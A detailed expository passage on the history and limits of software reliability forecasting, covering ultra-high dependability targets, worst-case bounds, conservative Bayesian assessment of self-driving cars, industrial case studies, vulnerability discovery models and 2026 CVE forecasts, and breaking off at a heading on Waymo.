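Recalibration improves forecasts of the next failure by learning from earlier ones, but some software must fail so rarely that there is almost nothing to learn from. For civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this target reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show in advance that complex software met it. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which they had first presented in 1991.

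### Testing for a billion hours

The direct method is to run the software and wait for it to fail. Butler and Finelli take a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
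| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test without failures takes just as long. A failure rate of λ can be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence only if the chance of running for t hours without failing, e^(−λt), is 5 per cent or less, so t must be at least about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Faster testing helps if the system handles few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, and its computer has little spare processing speed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation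 is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If the versions fail independently, short tests of each are enough to predict a very low failure rate for the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that two would then fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. But if joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing has a 92 per cent chance of revealing none, and the system is over 300 times worse than the calculation implies. Experiments did not support the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so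 separate teams tend to go wrong on the same ones.

### Following the trend downwards

A growth model estimates the failure rate after the latest repair from the whole failure history, so it might need less testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on Nagel and Skrivan's NASA data, in which each repair removed a roughly constant proportion of the failure rate. In one program, the recorded failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077, but flight-control software with ten inputs a second would need about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

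If the fitted trend held, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs. But programmers cannot repair a fault until it causes a failure, and the 23rd fault would do so only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. The expected wait for that fault alone is 340,000 years. For the six programs in the NASA report, the wait for the last necessary repair ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a system that receives one input a minute in use and is tested 1,000 times faster, the waits were 19 to 66 years.

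These calculations also depend on the trend continuing. The recorded probabilities cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds more than eleven. The u-plot and prequential likelihood cannot test a forecast so far outside the data, because they can only score predictions against observed failures. Butler and Finelli add that a growth model that does well at moderate failure rates could do worse than other models at very low ones, and that no feasible experiment would show this.

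Littlewood and Strigini show that returns diminish at ordinary failure rates too. In tests of a command-and-control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The total test time was 22 times the estimated mean at the start of this period and about 70 times at the end. Returns diminish because programmers first find the faults that cause failures most often, which also explains Adams's 5,000-year faults. A better growth model would not help, because the failure record contains too little information about the remaining faults.

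### The latest repair

If the latest repair introduced a new fault, the failure history contains no sign of it, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm it can do.

Suppose the trend puts a program's failure rate at 0.001 per hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the last repair introduced a fault that causes one failure an hour. The expected failure rate is then 0.011 per hour, eleven times the trend's figure. At very low failure rates, even a much smaller chance of a bad repair matters. If a repair has a one-in-a-million chance of adding a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours, the expected failure rate rises by one failure in a billion hours, which is the most the airliner is allowed.

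In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to records from Waymo's self-driving cars and recalibrated them. They warn that even a model with an excellent record cannot give high confidence in the prediction after the latest change, because a sudden increase in the failure rate would not affect the model's predictions until the next failure. Recalibration has the same limit, since it uses only the effects of earlier repairs. An occasional bad prediction of this kind may be tolerable when planning tests, but for a safety-critical system, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

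### What a failure-free run shows

Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple formula for how much confidence such a run should give. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely. The program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, which has a probability of e^(−λt₀). By Bayes' theorem, the density of λ becomes

t₀e^(−λt₀)

The probability of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt), averaged over this density:

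R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. An assessor would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

This is the Pareto distribution from Littlewood and Verrall's growth model with α = 1, and its mean is infinite. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior belief is unrealistic, since few people would think a failure rate of a million per hour as likely as one per hour. A different vague prior would change the answer somewhat, but it could not close a gap of several powers of ten between the available testing time and the required reliability.

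### Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case

Growth models try to give the best estimate of a program's future failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, instead calculated how bad the rate could be. A fault with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of causing no failure in T hours. If it does cause one, programmers remove it. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is therefore

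λe^(−λT)

A fault with a high rate is unlikely to last that long, and one with a low rate does little harm if it does. The table shows the effect of 10,000 hours of use:

| Rate of the fault (failures per hour) | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution (failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 0.000037 |
| 0.00001 | 90% | 0.000009 |

To find the worst rate, set the derivative with respect to λ to zero:

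(1 − λT)e^(−λT) = 0

The solution is λ = 1/T, and the contribution at that rate is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate. For a program that started with N faults,

expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the limit is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one failure in about 270 hours. The formula requires only the hours of use and an estimate of the number of faults, N, which an analyst might base on the size of the program. It does not use the failure record.

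The limit applies to the average over many such programs, so a particular program can exceed it. If all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, about 37 of them would survive, and chance would rarely push the actual failure rate more than a quarter above the limit. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) explains that if a program has only one fault, and it has the worst rate, there is a 37 per cent chance that the fault survives and the program fails at e times the limit. Otherwise the fault is gone.

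The derivation drops the Jelinski–Moranda assumption of equal fault rates but still assumes a stable operational profile, independent faults and immediate, perfect repairs. If a fault must cause d failures before anyone finds it, the limit is d times as high. A fault that a repair introduces at time c contributes at most 1/(e(T − c)). Long after the repair, this limit is close to that for an original fault. Just after the repair, T − c is close to zero and the limit is very large, so the latest repair is as much of a problem here as for growth models.

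Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of data. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 faults between them, most of the times to failure were longer than the worst-case mean. Only one was far shorter, and a faulty repair caused it. For Musa's System 1 and SS3, the average time between failures was sometimes shorter than the theory allows, though the long-term trend roughly agreed with it. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that the testers had started using the software in new ways, but Musa's data do not include enough background to check this. For the Tropico-R telephone exchange, the mean time to failure was at times more than ten times the worst-case value. The mean fell late in the record, apparently when the exchange went into service at new sites.

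These comparisons test the formula more than its use in practice, because Bishop and Bloomfield based N on faults already found. They used the known total for the experiment and increased the number of known faults by half for the other systems. A real user would have to estimate N in advance. However, doubling the estimate of N only doubles the limit, whereas a small error in the Jelinski–Moranda estimate can make a faulty program look perfect.

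The limit is usually pessimistic, since it is reached only if every fault has a rate of 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, found that the limit could be two or three times lower if the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve with the spread typical of large programs. That reduction is useful for ordinary software but far too small for an airliner. Even if a program has only one fault, the original formula requires 370 million hours of use, or 42,000 years, to guarantee an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours.

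A program is more likely to survive if there is a good chance that it has no dangerous faults. With a single fault at its worst rate, it has a 75 per cent chance of surviving another T hours. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the fault exists, the figure rises to 97.5 per cent, and the chance of a dangerous failure never exceeds 10 per cent however long the program runs. But Bishop and Bloomfield found it hard to make a convincing case that a program is likely to be free of dangerous faults. They suggest testing as though one fault were present even when the assessor thinks there is probably none.

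### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor often knows something about a system before testing it, but not enough to give a probability for every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs gives after the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and others.

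Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, a rate written here as p. Suppose a company aims for a rate ε that is 100 times lower. Before any road tests, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets this goal. The car then drives n miles without a fatality.

The worst prior puts all its probability on two values. The share θ goes to ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes to a rate just above p, where the car is less safe than a human driver but the difference is as hard as possible to detect. The assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

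θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For 95 per cent confidence, the number of miles is approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues give the results for a θ of 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two rows follow from the same formula:

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
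|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation found that the classical method, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million miles of driving. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour. Strong prior confidence cuts the required distance by three-quarters, while weak confidence nearly doubles it.

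The method requires far more driving after a fatality. After one fatality, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. An assessor who initially treated all rates as equally likely would need only 1.15 billion. The method also cannot support a claim that the fatality rate is below the company's goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

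The formula assumes that each mile is independent. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption and find that an assessor with too little initial confidence can end up less confident after a long run of successes. The run may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the system is unreliable and fails in clusters, none of which has occurred during the test so far.

### Justifying the prior confidence

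The last row of the table shows the weakness of relying on prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no further evidence, but still has to justify being so sure. Road testing cannot provide that justification, because an assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely would need about 21 billion fatality-free miles to become 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

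Littlewood and Strigini had raised the same objection in 1993. In their example, an assessor wants to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior distribution that leads to this conclusion, the assessor must believe before the test that the program has a 46 per cent chance of lasting that long. The test raises that chance by only four percentage points.

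A developer's good record can give some confidence in its next product. If all of its last n products met the requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion of its methods, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8 per cent chance of missing the requirement. Even this figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones and someone has established that each of the ten was reliable enough. Mathematical proof that a program is correct is another possible source of confidence, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

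Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about the design of the car. A simple safety system that can stop the car need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But they say the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs remains unsolved.

The method is more useful when the requirement is less extreme. Suppose a company wants to show that an inspection robot on an offshore rig fails less than once in 1,000 miles, and the company is already 90 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. The company then needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by the classical method. The prior confidence of 90 per cent is also easier to defend here, because the company can test it directly by driving the robot tens of thousands of miles.

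Later work has tried to carry confidence over from one version or setting to another. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply the conservative method to software that replaces an older system and is probably better. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer conditions in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. They assume that the software stays the same and leave updates for future work. After an update, the assessor would need grounds other than the old version's record for believing that the new version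 is no worse.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new system gradually. A small fleet limits the harm while confidence is low, and safe operation then justifies a larger one. With this approach, some of the evidence has to come from the public's use of the system.

Regulators have dealt with these limits in different ways. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini criticised prescribes good development practice and sets no numerical failure rate for software, because its drafters had found no trustworthy way to estimate one. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, designers were never to assume a probability of failure below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

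## 1996 to 2026: use in industry and later tests of accuracy

Most commercial software can be allowed to fail far more often than an airliner's flight controls, so its makers can use rougher forecasts. Tandem Computers, which sold machines to businesses that needed continuous service, wanted to know before each software release how many faults customers would later find. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) compared forecasts from Tandem's test data with the faults found in the following year.

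### Tandem's four releases

Each week, Tandem recorded the processor hours its testers had used and the new faults they had found, leaving out minor ones. Wood fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to these totals. Subtracting the faults already found from the curve's total gives an estimate of the number still to be found. To keep Tandem's figures confidential, Wood scaled all the counts so that testing found 100 faults in Release 1.

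| Release | Faults found in testing | Forecast of faults remaining | Faults found in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four separate forecasts were very close, but the one for Release 2 was eight times too high. Release 2 was a preliminary version, and the count may have been low because few customers used it. Release 3 was almost the same program with some new features, and the tests of the two overlapped. Wood therefore treated them as a single program that received new code partway through testing. He fitted one curve to the data from before the new code was added and another to the data from afterward. He used these curves to adjust the recorded times to when the faults would probably have appeared if all the code had been there from the start. A curve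 fitted to the adjusted times gave the combined forecast of 33.

Wood admits that no single method worked for every release. For Release 4 he added test hours from other groups, because they were reporting many of the faults. He says he made such changes during the work, when the differences between releases became obvious, not with hindsight. But he writes that he examined Release 2 more closely because its forecast had been much too high.

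The choice of fitting method also made the forecasts more accurate. Wood preferred a version of least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the recorded totals, partly because its predictions agreed slightly better with the number of faults found after release. With maximum likelihood, the four separate forecasts would have been 22, 68, 17 and 20, the last more than twice the actual figure of nine. The 90 per cent limits for Release 4 ran from 9 to 64 remaining faults, too wide a range to help much in planning customer support.

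Wood did not compare his forecasts with a rule of thumb. Release 1 had 34 faults in its first year for every 100 found in testing. Applying that ratio to the later releases gives 21 faults for Release 3, 14 for Release 4 and 62 for Releases 2 and 3 combined. The rule is slightly more accurate than the growth model for Release 3, but less accurate for Release 4 and much less accurate for Releases 2 and 3 combined. The growth model therefore seems to have been more accurate overall, though there are very few cases.

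Wood also fitted nine growth models to Release 1, where testing and the first year of use revealed 134 faults. The Goel–Okumoto model estimated 133. Three models with S-shaped curves, in which discoveries speed up before they slow down, gave between 102 and 112. Musa and Okumoto's model gave 160, and Littlewood's 1981 model gave 462, although it had been one of the most accurate on Musa's System 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Littlewood's model, because its total includes faults so rare that nobody would encounter them for centuries. Wood avoided that problem for Musa and Okumoto's curve, which has no finite total, by stopping it at a chosen point. A fairer test would have used each model to predict how many faults would appear in a year of customer use, but Wood had no reliable way to convert customer use into test hours.

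Wood's results strongly support Musa's case for processor time. For Release 4, the processor-time estimates of the total stayed between 48 and 52 over the last five weeks of testing. When he used calendar time, the model could not be fitted until week 15, and the estimates then fell from 457 to 85 over the same five weeks. Counting test cases also worked badly, because testers ran many quick and simple tests early.

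Even when testing was measured in processor time, the estimates usually stabilized only after about 60 per cent of the test period, and those for Release 3 took longer. Over its last five weeks, the forecast of remaining faults fell from 109 to 50, 34, 27 and then 23, while testers found only seven more faults. A manager could have used the last forecast to decide whether to release the program, but the earlier ones would have been misleading for planning the tests.

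### The Space Shuttle

Norman Schneidewind applied his own growth model to the Space Shuttle's main flight software. The model uses the same exponential curve as Goel and Okumoto's, but lets the analyst leave out the earliest failures if that improves the fit. In *Applying reliability models to the maintenance of Space Shuttle software*, Schneidewind (1992) used the records of three modules that ran day and night. He fitted the curve to the first 20 periods of 30 days and compared its forecasts with the rest of the record.

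| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first 20 periods | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Forecast of later failures | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Later failures on record | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Period when testing could stop, by the forecast | 52.9 | 54.0 | 63.0 |
| Period of the last failure on record | 64 | 44 | 66 |

The three forecasts add up to about four failures, and seven occurred. If the forecasts were correct, seven or more failures would still occur by chance about one time in eight, so the counts are no evidence against the growth model.

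The stopping times did worse. Schneidewind proposed stopping testing when the expected number of remaining failures had fallen to a thousandth of the total. According to the fitted curves, each module then had only about a 1.3 per cent chance of ever failing again. Yet module 1 failed 11 months after its stopping time, and module 3 three months after. If the curves had been right, the chance of two or more of the three modules failing after their stopping times would have been less than 1 in 2,000.

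The calculation treats the fitted parameters as exact, although they came from ten to twelve failures per module. A small error in the rate of decline has little effect on forecasts for the next few periods but a large effect on forecasts 30 or 40 periods ahead.

Schneidewind also used the forecasts to divide test time among the modules according to the number of failures he expected in each. Of 30 further periods, module 1 received 7 and the other two about 11.5 each. Testing then revealed no failures in module 1 and one in each of the others. The failures were in the modules where he expected more, but two failures are too few to show that this division was better than an equal one.

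### Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. In the early 2000s researchers began fitting growth models to the dates on which people discovered vulnerabilities, and called the results vulnerability discovery models. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, tested these models more strictly than was usual, using the u-plot and prequential likelihood. The data came from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security and publish every change to the code.

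Ozment traced each vulnerability through old versions of the code to find when it was introduced. He kept those already in version 2.2 that were discovered between December 1997 and May 2002. Deciding what to count was difficult because one patch might repair several flaws, or a searcher who found one flaw might quickly find similar ones nearby. There were 68 discoveries when related flaws were treated as one, and 79 when they were counted separately.

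That choice decided the outcome. All seven growth models failed at least one of Ozment's tests on the 79 separate flaws, but three passed on the 68 grouped discoveries:

| Growth model | u-plot distance | y-plot distance | Expected days to the next discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.12 | 0.20 | 42.5 |
| Geometric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 33.1 |
| Littlewood–Verrall | 0.18 | 0.14 | 33.8 |

Grouping makes sense in theory, because growth models assume that failures are independent. But Ozment himself calls any such data filtering suspect, and he planned to check the result on three more years of records.

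Ozment ranked Musa and Okumoto's model first. The prequential likelihood scores he published appear to be logarithms with the sign reversed. If so, the model's likelihood was about seven times that of the geometric model and nine times that of Littlewood and Verrall's. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because even a model that predicts with the true probabilities can have a likelihood nine times smaller than a rival's, with a probability of up to 11 per cent. Ozment also used Musa and Okumoto's model to estimate that 58.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities had been found. That figure is hard to interpret, because the model's expected total number of vulnerabilities is unlimited.

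The Laplace test, which is simpler, raised a more serious doubt. It checks whether events fall mainly in the first or second half of the period, and it did not rule out a constant rate for the 68 discoveries. A growth model can make acceptable forecasts of the next discovery when the rate hardly changes, so passing the u-plot test does not show whether the vulnerabilities are running out.

### Discovery depends on who is looking

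In ordinary testing, hours of running time are a reasonable measure of exposure. But people mostly find vulnerabilities by looking for them, so exposure depends on how many people are searching, how long they spend and how skilled they are, and nobody recorded these for OpenBSD.

Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities left, each with a chance φ of being found per hour of searching, and people search for E hours a month. The expected number of discoveries per month is

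φNE

If the number of vulnerabilities left in a program halves while the effort spent looking for them doubles, the number of discoveries stays the same. Someone who sees only the discovery dates would wrongly conclude that the program had not improved. Ozment thought interest in computer security had grown rapidly during his study, which would make OpenBSD look less secure than it was. He suggested estimating effort from the number of people who posted to security mailing lists.

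Attackers also choose unusual inputs on purpose, so normal use is a poor guide to how often they will reach a fault. Ozment argues that over a long period and across many sites, the operational profile includes every possible input. Even if it does, the growth model requires the frequency of each input to stay roughly the same, and attackers change their methods.

Longer records did show a decline. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* extended the OpenBSD study to seven and a half years and fifteen versions. It found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting fewer of the vulnerabilities present when the study began, which made up 62 per cent of all those reported. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine. They found that both became less vulnerable, but add that today's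 developers do not necessarily write more secure code. A decline in reports is better evidence of improvement when interest in security is growing than when the amount of searching is steady, but without figures for search effort nobody can say how many vulnerabilities remain.

Ozment, in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, later judged most work of this kind theoretically unsound, particularly because it assumed that discoveries were independent. As one remedy, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, include the different activities that testers carry out, which earlier discovery models had left out. This requires an organisation to record what its own testers do, and it cannot capture outsiders' work.

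### Vulnerability forecasts in 2026

Forecasters also try to predict how many vulnerabilities the whole industry will publish. Most published vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of 59,427 new entries for the year, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). FIRST (2026) advised organisations to prepare for more security work.

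In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) assessed the forecast after four months and concluded that it had failed. The catalogue had gained 20,293 entries, 46 per cent more than the 13,873 he had expected from the forecast. But he gives the February forecast for the full year as 43,757, which does not match the published median and is below the 2025 total of 48,185. Spread evenly over the year, the published median implies about 19,500 entries by the end of April, and the actual count was only about 4 per cent higher than that.

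Gamblin's breakdown of the growth doesn't depend on that figure. Compared with the same months of 2025, entries from the code-hosting company GitHub rose from 785 to 4,313, largely because its staff were giving CVE numbers to vulnerabilities they had already published elsewhere. Entries from VulnCheck, which numbers vulnerabilities that no other body has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin concluded that software had not suddenly become less secure. He also expected fewer than 1 per cent of the new entries from these two bodies to need urgent attention, either because attackers were known to use the vulnerability or because the estimated chance of an attack was above 10 per cent.

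AI accounted for little of the increase in those months. Fewer than 1 per cent of the new entries were AI discoveries, and VulnCheck credited 40 to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Entries from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rose from 73 to 176, partly because Anthropic's models were searching its code. The models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer version found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Those 271 bugs outnumber all of Mozilla's entries for the four months, so the catalogue is a poor measure of how much AI has found.

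These searches are an extreme case of the problem of effort. The 271 bugs found in Firefox had been there all along, and repairing them made it safer, but a growth model fitted to discovery dates would show a sharp fall in reliability because so many were found at once. A lull afterwards could mean that few bugs remained or that the search had moved to other programs.

By the middle of the year, AI was having a larger effect. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, examined a spike in vulnerabilities disclosed by large software makers and suppliers. It concluded that easier discovery almost certainly caused some of the increase, but that more people may also have been looking. Public counts leave out vulnerabilities that the finders have not yet disclosed, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

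The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports nearly 50 per cent more entries in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, while the share rated critical roughly halved. It gives FIRST's mid-year forecast for the full year as about 66,000, which is 11 per cent above the February median and well inside the February interval. However, the top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, so nearly any plausible total would have fallen inside it.

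### Outages in services that keep changing

Yim rejected growth models for outages in machine-learning services because constant updates leave no fixed set of faults, and tested four general forecasting methods instead. The simplest predicts that next month will have as many outages as this month. A moving average uses the mean of the last several months, and an autoregressive forecaster uses a weighted sum of recent months. The fourth, TimesFM, is a large neural network trained on many other time series, such as internet searches and visits to Wikipedia pages.

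Yim used the first year for training and forecast each month of the next six years from the months before it. TimesFM had the smallest average error, but it was only 1.3 per cent smaller than that of a six-month moving average. When the errors were squared, which gives more weight to large errors, the advantage was 12.4 per cent. TimesFM did well in the early years, when outages varied widely. Over the last two years, which were steadier, the best moving average had an error 13 per cent smaller than that of the best version of TimesFM.

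Engineers had also labelled many outages by cause, using eight categories such as lack of capacity, faulty data and experiments on the live service. No forecaster was best for all eight. In the last two years, the moving average was best for outages caused by databases, user-facing servers, machine learning and lack of capacity. TimesFM was best for those caused by migrations of systems or data, and the autoregressive forecaster for those caused by experiments. For the other two causes, the best forecaster depended on how Yim measured the errors. The patterns of the outages explain some of these differences. A moving average reacts too slowly to a one-month spike, and the autoregressive forecaster often predicted further growth just as a spike ended.

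Yim then forecast a full year of outages caused by experiments. For the year's total, the autoregressive forecast was 6 per cent too low, TimesFM was 9 per cent too low and the moving average was 2 per cent too high. These errors are small partly because monthly errors cancelled out. The autoregressive forecast, for example, was much too low in the second and fifth months and too high in the eleventh. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because each method used the number of past months that had worked best over the last two years, which included the year being forecast.

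Growth models were not among the four methods, so the study cannot show that they would have done worse. Yim argues against them from their assumptions and from fits to past outages. Yim concluded that simple growth models were inadequate because the best-fitting curves had two parameters. But a uniform distribution of outages, meaning a constant rate, also fitted the weekly and monthly totals acceptably. Continual updates are a good reason to doubt that the number of faults will fall to zero, but someone could still use a growth model to forecast the next month if they compared its accuracy with that of a moving average.

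### Fits presented as forecasts

The best moving average would be an obvious baseline for testing any new growth model, but much of the later research made no forecasts. In February 2025 Derek Jones, who writes the Shape of Code blog, complained on a mailing list for safety engineers that he had read many papers on software reliability without finding one that compared the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. He said researchers preferred to compare how well different curves fitted old data, and he wondered whether that was because their forecasts were poor.

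Littlewood (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, replied that Jones had perhaps been looking in the wrong places. Littlewood and his colleagues had published methods for making this comparison and correcting the forecasts about forty years earlier. He had stopped working on growth models long ago because the field had become a "cottage industry" of small changes that brought "only very minor benefits in model accuracy". He thought that applying several existing models and checking their forecasts would often work as well. He agreed with Jones that published data were still scarce.

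Jones (2025) replied in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* that he would reread the papers, but that the u-plot needed larger data sets to validate it. He called the u-plot "an idea in waiting". He hoped that more data would come from fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs until it fails. Fuzzing resembles Nagel and Skrivan's repeated debugging runs of the 1980s and could supply far more failures. But the researchers Jones had asked for data had so far recorded little of what he needed, because they wanted to improve fuzzing rather than study reliability.

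Littlewood is right that the comparisons exist, and Brocklehurst's thesis contains many. The u-plot is also valid for small data sets, because the behaviour of correct predictions follows from probability theory. But it has little power to detect errors when the record is short, and most of Brocklehurst's comparisons used failures from a single workstation. Jones's doubts about the evidence that recalibration works on software in general are therefore reasonable.

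The two also had different standards in mind. The day before the exchange, Shape of Code had concluded that no growth model gives a good enough estimate of the chance that a fault will appear in an hour of operation, and that the problem may have no solution. Jones saw some hope in statistical work on similar problems, such as estimating the sizes of undiscovered oil fields. Littlewood's methods choose the best available forecast of the next failure, which is a much easier standard to meet.

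Jones's complaint still applies to recent work. *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) fits growth curves to fault records from Apache open-source projects and tests their predictive ability by k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k groups and predicts each group from all the others. In all but at most one round, the curve is therefore fitted to data from after some of the failures it predicts. Estimating a total for week 50 from the totals for weeks 49 and 51 is much easier than forecasting it using only data up to week 49.

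Özkan, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Software Reliability in Softwarized Networks*, set the more realistic task of predicting the number of bugs in a new release from the code and bug history of earlier ones. They applied the method to two open-source projects. Its accuracy differed between them, which is a reason to test such a method on each project before relying on it.

A fitted curve can also seem to show more about the past than the data support. Huynh's curve for the IBM failure history began to flatten only after the 14 days of data had ended. Huynh also fitted three other growth curves to the same data. One switched between steepening and flattening twice, another did so once, and the Goel–Okumoto curve never did. Huynh could classify the shape of each fitted curve correctly without learning the shape of the true trend. The true trend was known in 1,000 simulated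 histories, and the fitted curve had the wrong number of switches in 355 of them.

Forecasts could change even when the shape stayed the same. Huynh refitted some of the curves with an extra restriction from their original publications. This changed the number of switches in 6 of 18 comparisons, but changed the forecast by more than 5 per cent in 17.

Huynh also tested the IBM curve on the seven days left out of the fit. It predicted 19.1 failures and 16 occurred, a difference well within the range of chance. But the program had failed 30 times in the first 14 days, and assuming the same average rate for the next seven gives 15 failures, which is closer to the actual count.

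## 2017 to 2026: disengagements of self-driving cars

A growth model needs a record of failures and a measure of exposure, and public data on AI systems seldom include both. Data from tests of self-driving cars in California are an exception. Since 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test them on public roads to report how far the cars drove and how often they left autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) described these figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

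California's old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The resulting record resembles the ones Musa collected at Bell Laboratories because it includes events and exposure, and because the companies update the software between events.

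The disengagement reports do not show when a company changed its software, so outsiders cannot match a repair to the failure that prompted it. Retraining a neural network may change how a car behaves in many situations at once, whereas in most growth models a repair removes a single fault. Companies also choose where to test, so the operational profile can change at any time.

### Forecasts for Waymo

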